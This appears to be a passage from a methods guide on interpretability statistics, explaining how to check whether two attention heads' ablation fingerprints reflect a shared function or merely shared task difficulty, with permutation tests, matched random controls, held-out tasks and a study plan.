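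- Do the components influence the difficulty variable? If they account for much of its variance, a measure from outside the model is safer.
- Did the model's answers determine which questions the study includes? If so, the researcher should repeat the analysis with all the questions, or limit the claim to questions that the model gets right.
- Do headroom and the amount of work vary separately across the tasks? If they don't, as in the example with eight tasks, no regression can separate them, and the researcher needs different tasks.

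## Testing whether an adjusted similarity is real

An adjusted similarity of 0.5 could reflect a function that two components share, or difficulty that the regression failed to remove. A value near zero could mean that the components share nothing besides the effect of difficulty, or that noise has hidden what they share. Each of the following checks detects a different error, and the first few have to come before the adjustment.

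### Reliability and separate questions

A researcher should first check whether the fingerprints are reliable enough to compare, by correlating each component's effects on two random halves of the questions. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did something similar for circuits in models that grade text, averaging over ten random splits. The number of examples varied from 145 to 500, so comparing circuits from different numbers of examples would have confused stability with sample size. In one model, some circuits were stable between halves but did not reproduce the model's behaviour. High reliability rules out noise but not other errors, since a fingerprint that reflects only difficulty can be perfectly reliable.

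It also matters which list the researcher tests. Huang ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their effect on copying, and the rankings from two halves of the examples correlated at 0.974. That correlation measures the reliability of a task profile, but the fingerprint of a single head could still be unreliable, for instance if the head's effects hardly differ between tasks.

To keep errors in a shared baseline from creating a correlation, the researcher can divide each task's questions into three parts. The first is used to estimate difficulty, the second to measure one component's effects, and the third to measure the other's. For two components with no effect, this lowers the expected correlation from 0.5 to zero. The researcher can also estimate difficulty from other models' failure rates instead of the first part.

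### Matched random components

Some components look important only because removing almost anything near them does damage. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave OLMo 1B sequences to continue, such as days of the week, and the model got 80.5% of them right. Xu then disabled the five heads that attended most strongly from the last item to itself, all of which were in the first layer, and accuracy fell to zero. But disabling five random heads from the same layer also cut accuracy, by 40.7 points. The rest of the network depends on processing done in that layer.

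One random set is not enough for a reliable comparison. Over ten sets, the average drop was 57.5 points with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the selected heads did 1.4 times as much damage as random ones, not twice as much. Even that ratio is hard to interpret, since accuracy could not fall by more than 80.5 points. In another model, Pythia 1B, the heads selected for the same task cut accuracy by 38 points and random sets cut it by 21 on average, but one random set cut it by 73. The control was much more informative for a task about predicting a later year. The selected heads, spread over five later layers, cut Pythia's accuracy by 69 points, while the random sets had no effect.

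Ten sets are also too few for a significance test. Huang calculates the p-value as

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random sets and k is the number that do at least as much damage as the selected one. With ten sets, p can't be lower than 1/11, or 0.09. Huang ablated every head once and then drew 1,000 random sets from the list of effects, which required no further runs. The five heads selected for copying had an average effect of 0.412 on new examples, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. No random set reached 0.412, so p was 0.001. This method is cheap, but it averages the effects of removing heads one at a time, so it would miss damage that occurs only when several are missing.

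A matched control can also be part of the effect itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, studied heads that find relevant evidence in long inputs, and defined the effect of removing a set S of heads as

E(S) = r̄ − t

Here t is the score after removing S, and r̄ is the average score after removing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as S. The three random sets came from outside the retrieval heads, and all scores came from examples that were not used to select heads. In one test, the model had to report a six-digit number spoken in a video. Removing the top 5% of heads lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 98.3% to 0%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 96.9%, so E was 96.9 points.

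Subtracting a control doesn't necessarily remove difficulty. In the earlier headroom example, removing one component lowers scores by 13, 9, 5 and 1 points, and removing the other lowers them by 39, 27, 15 and 3. If the first is the control for the second, E is 26, 18, 10 and 2, which is still proportional to headroom. Wang and colleagues report E on eight benchmarks for a small set of heads. These values correlate with the intact model's scores at about 0.61 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and −0.04 in SALMONN Pro 4B. With only eight benchmarks, neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but the first shows why a researcher should regress out difficulty after subtracting the control.

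Each component needs its own random sets, because subtracting the same r̄ from two fingerprints gives them a shared error. As a further control, a researcher can compute the adjusted similarity of random pairs of heads from the same layers. If many random pairs reach 0.5, a value of 0.5 for the selected pair is no evidence of a special relationship.

### When similarity remains after the adjustment

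Regression can leave some influence of difficulty in the residuals, especially when the true relation is curved. Permutation within difficulty bins tests for this. The researcher sorts the tasks into bins of similar difficulty, shuffles one component's residuals among the tasks in each bin, and recalculates the correlation. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher uses Huang's formula to calculate a p-value, where k is now the number of shuffles whose correlation is at least as high as the real one.

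Shuffling within difficulty bins breaks the task-by-task match between the two lists but keeps any remaining differences between difficulty levels. If those differences produce the similarity, the shuffled lists will be about as similar as the real ones. Shuffling across all tasks would remove the differences too, so the real correlation would look unusually high even if it came only from difficulty.

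In the eight-task example, components A and C both had residuals of 2, 2, −2 and −2 on the easy tasks and the same on the hard ones. Two values of 2 and two of −2 can be arranged in six ways within a bin, which makes 36 combinations across both bins. Only one gives a correlation of 1, so the exact p-value is 1/36, or 0.028.

The test depends on tasks in the same bin being similarly difficult. If the difficulty variable is noisy, their true difficulty will still vary, and two components can agree because of that variation. Repeating the analysis with other difficulty variables helps to detect this. A similarity that keeps falling as the measurement of difficulty improves probably comes from difficulty.

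Testing on held-out tasks guards against chance findings. Twelve heads form 66 pairs, and even if no two heads were related, the most similar pair across 40 tasks would have an adjusted similarity of nearly 0.4. A researcher who picks out that pair should test it on tasks not used to choose it, with regression lines fitted to the original tasks.

The held-out tasks should also differ in kind from the original ones. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from language models' activations. The probe for Llama-2-7B explained 88% of the variance for new places chosen at random. When a whole continent was held out at a time, the probe's predictions were worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. A similarity between two heads that holds for new addition problems may likewise fail for every task that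 isn't arithmetic.

### When similarity disappears after the adjustment

A fall in similarity also needs a control, because removing part of any data can change a correlation. Barenholtz faced this problem when testing how much of the probes' success came from simple word associations. The test used regression to predict the model's activations from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz then subtracted the predictions and retrained the probe on what was left. The subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the activations, but in Llama-2-7B the probe went from explaining 88% of the variance in latitude and longitude to explaining between 27% and 39%.

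Barenholtz ran two null tests, which repeat the removal with something irrelevant. To check whether removing that much variance would cause the loss whatever its content, Barenholtz removed random directions that accounted for the same share of variance. To check whether the regression procedure itself caused the loss, Barenholtz repeated it with the static vectors assigned to the wrong places. Neither test changed the probe's performance much, so the loss depended on what the static vectors encode about each place.

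To adapt the wrong-item test to difficulty, the researcher shuffles the difficulty values among the tasks and repeats the regression. In the eight-task example, there are 70 ways to assign four baselines of 90% and four of 50%. Only the correct assignment and the one that swaps the easy and hard tasks reduce the similarity of A and B from 0.80 to 0. The other 68 leave it at 0.64 or higher. The fall to zero therefore depends on which tasks are easy, with a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029.

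The equal-variance test is harder to adapt. Difficulty is a single direction in the space of tasks, but it can account for most of the variance in the fingerprints, so matching it can take many random directions. With 40 tasks, subtracting each fingerprint's average leaves 39 dimensions. If difficulty explains 80% of the variance, matching it takes about 31 random directions, which leaves only eight dimensions, and correlations in so few dimensions vary widely by chance. The researcher should repeat the test many times and count how often the similarity falls as far as it did when difficulty was removed. If it often does, the original fall is weak evidence that difficulty was responsible.

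### Scale or pattern

A correlation doesn't show whether one component is simply a stronger version of another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared two ways of predicting one set of effects from another. They asked models to answer as a particular kind of person and measured how much the answer changed when they altered one attribute, such as tolerance of risk. For each attribute, let x be this effect in a model before instruction training and y the effect afterwards. The two predictions were

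- one shared multiplier: ŷ = g·x
- specific multipliers: ŷ = g(a,b)·x, with a separate g for each attribute a and task category b

With 57 attributes and three task categories, there were 171 specific multipliers. These always fit the data they are estimated from at least as well as a single shared multiplier does, so Zhou and colleagues estimated them from 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. If training only scaled every effect by the same factor, the specific multipliers could have no real advantage over the shared one. In OLMo-3, they reduced the squared error by an extra 3.1% of the total squared effects. This improvement was small but statistically significant, so training had changed the pattern of effects as well as their size. Among the other six models, the improvement was significant only in Qwen2.5, at 1.3%.

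In a comparison of two components, x and y would be their residuals on the same task, with either one multiplier for all tasks or one for each family of tasks. If family-specific multipliers predict no better on new questions, one component may be a stronger version of the other. The test needs residuals because the raw effects of the two components in the headroom example fit a shared multiplier of 3 exactly. Noise can also distort the result by pulling multipliers towards zero, more so in families with unreliable effects. This can make family-specific multipliers look better even when the two components have the same true pattern.

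Zhou and colleagues also show why comparing the multipliers themselves is not enough. Multipliers estimated from differently worded prompts had uncentred correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but subtracting their average reduced the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.63.

### Varying difficulty and operation separately

All these checks use whatever tasks the researcher happened to have. A factorial design is stronger because the researcher chooses tasks that combine each operation with each level of difficulty. In the invented example below, the model's baseline accuracy is 90% on the easy tasks and 60% on the hard ones. Each entry shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses when a head is removed.

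| | Easy addition | Hard addition | Easy copying | Hard copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head F | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Head G | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Head H | 2 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Easy and hard addition differ only in difficulty, while addition and copying at the same level differ only in the operation. For head F, the operation makes a difference of 10 points and difficulty a difference of 4. For head G, difficulty makes a difference of 8 points and the operation makes none. Head H matters almost only for hard addition, as it might if it carried digits from one column to the next. A regression on baseline accuracy would remove part of head H's pattern as an effect of difficulty, but the table shows that difficulty has this effect only within addition.

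If a researcher matches tasks by choosing those on which a model scored 60% in one test, some of those scores will be due to luck, so accuracy needs checking on new questions. Tasks with equal accuracy can also differ in margin, the logit gap between right and wrong answers. Xu found that removing the heads selected for the later-year task in OLMo 1B lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but reduced this gap by 1.98.

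Wang and colleagues applied the same principle to a different factor, whether the evidence is spoken or shown. They put the same number into the same video either as speech or as on-screen text. Between 69% and 83% of the heads that attended most strongly to the evidence were the same in both versions. Across all heads, scores agreed less well between spoken digits and pictures, which also differ in content. This suggests that the content matters more than whether it is spoken or shown, although the study measured attention, not the effect of removing a head.

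### Testing a circuit on another task

If two tasks use the same mechanism, a circuit found on one should also work on the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with variants of four tasks in three models. The variants differed in complexity, such as two people or three in indirect object identification, or in syntax or subject matter. They measured how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by

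faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the logit gap between the right answer and a wrong one, and "nothing" means that they replaced every component's activity with activity from a different prompt. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. The division puts variants with large and small gaps on the same scale, much as dividing by headroom does for accuracy.

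A circuit counted as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation in the test examples could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction, and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on the first position but 0.27 on the eighth.

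Similarity would not have predicted these results well. The median Jaccard index of the circuits' connections was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. One-way transfer is to be expected if a harder variant needs everything an easier one does and more. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three.

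Successful transfer can be misleading too. Rai and colleagues found a circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity binding, a task about which object is in which box. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, although circuits found on either task alone barely worked on the other (−0.17 and 0.12). The mixed circuit had combined parts of both. A transfer test therefore needs a circuit found on only one task, and an unrelated task on which it should fail.

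Another test is to remove parts of a circuit. Li and Subramani separated the components that two circuits share from those that belong to only one. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removing the exclusive components damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more, so this test found clearly task-specific components only for addition.

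### A plan for 12 heads and 40 tasks

Twenty operations, each in an easy and a hard version, would make 40 tasks. With 600 questions per task, a researcher could use 200 to estimate difficulty and 400 to measure effects. Removing 12 heads one at a time would then require 192,000 answers from the model. If those heads come from four layers with 12 heads each, removing each of the other 36 for comparison would require another 576,000.

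Before measuring any effects, the researcher should fix:

- the 12 heads, how they were chosen, and which of the 66 pairs the study will test (all other pairs are exploratory)
- the replacement values and the performance measure, preferably the logit gap, with accuracy reported alongside it
- the main difficulty variable, at least one alternative from outside the model, and whether the regression includes a squared term
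- the operations to hold out, and the smallest adjusted similarity that would matter
- whether difficulty is likely to be a confounder or part of the mechanism

For every pair of heads, the study should report the raw similarity, the adjusted similarity under each difficulty variable, and the adjusted similarity on held-out operations, each with a 95% interval. It should also report the reliability of both heads' fingerprints before and after the adjustment, and the range of adjusted similarities among random pairs from the same layers. Publishing the full table of effects would let others try different adjustments.

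The easy and hard versions of an operation are not independent, so the researcher should shuffle the 20 operations in the same way at both levels of difficulty for the permutation test, and resample whole operations to calculate intervals. With two difficulty variables, an adjusted similarity of 0.60 has an interval of about 0.35 to 0.77 if all 40 tasks are independent, but 0.18 to 0.83 if the easy and hard versions always agree. Even with 40 independent tasks, an adjusted similarity of 0.05 has an interval of −0.27 to 0.36, so this design can rule out a strong remaining similarity but not a modest one.

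| Conclusion | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Shared function | The adjusted similarity is clearly above zero with every difficulty variable, higher than for nearly all random pairs, and present in held-out operations. At each level of difficulty, both heads matter for the same operations. |
| Shared difficulty | The raw similarity is high and the residuals are reliable, but the interval for the adjusted similarity excludes any value large enough to matter. Shuffled difficulty values do not produce the same fall. Both heads' effects change with difficulty within the same operation. |
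| No conclusion | The residuals are unreliable, the interval includes both zero and values large enough to matter, or the result depends on the difficulty variable. |

A pair's adjusted similarity can also be high but no higher than that of random pairs. In that case, the two heads share an effect with most of their neighbours, such as general damage to early processing, and the study should not describe this shared effect as a function specific to the pair.
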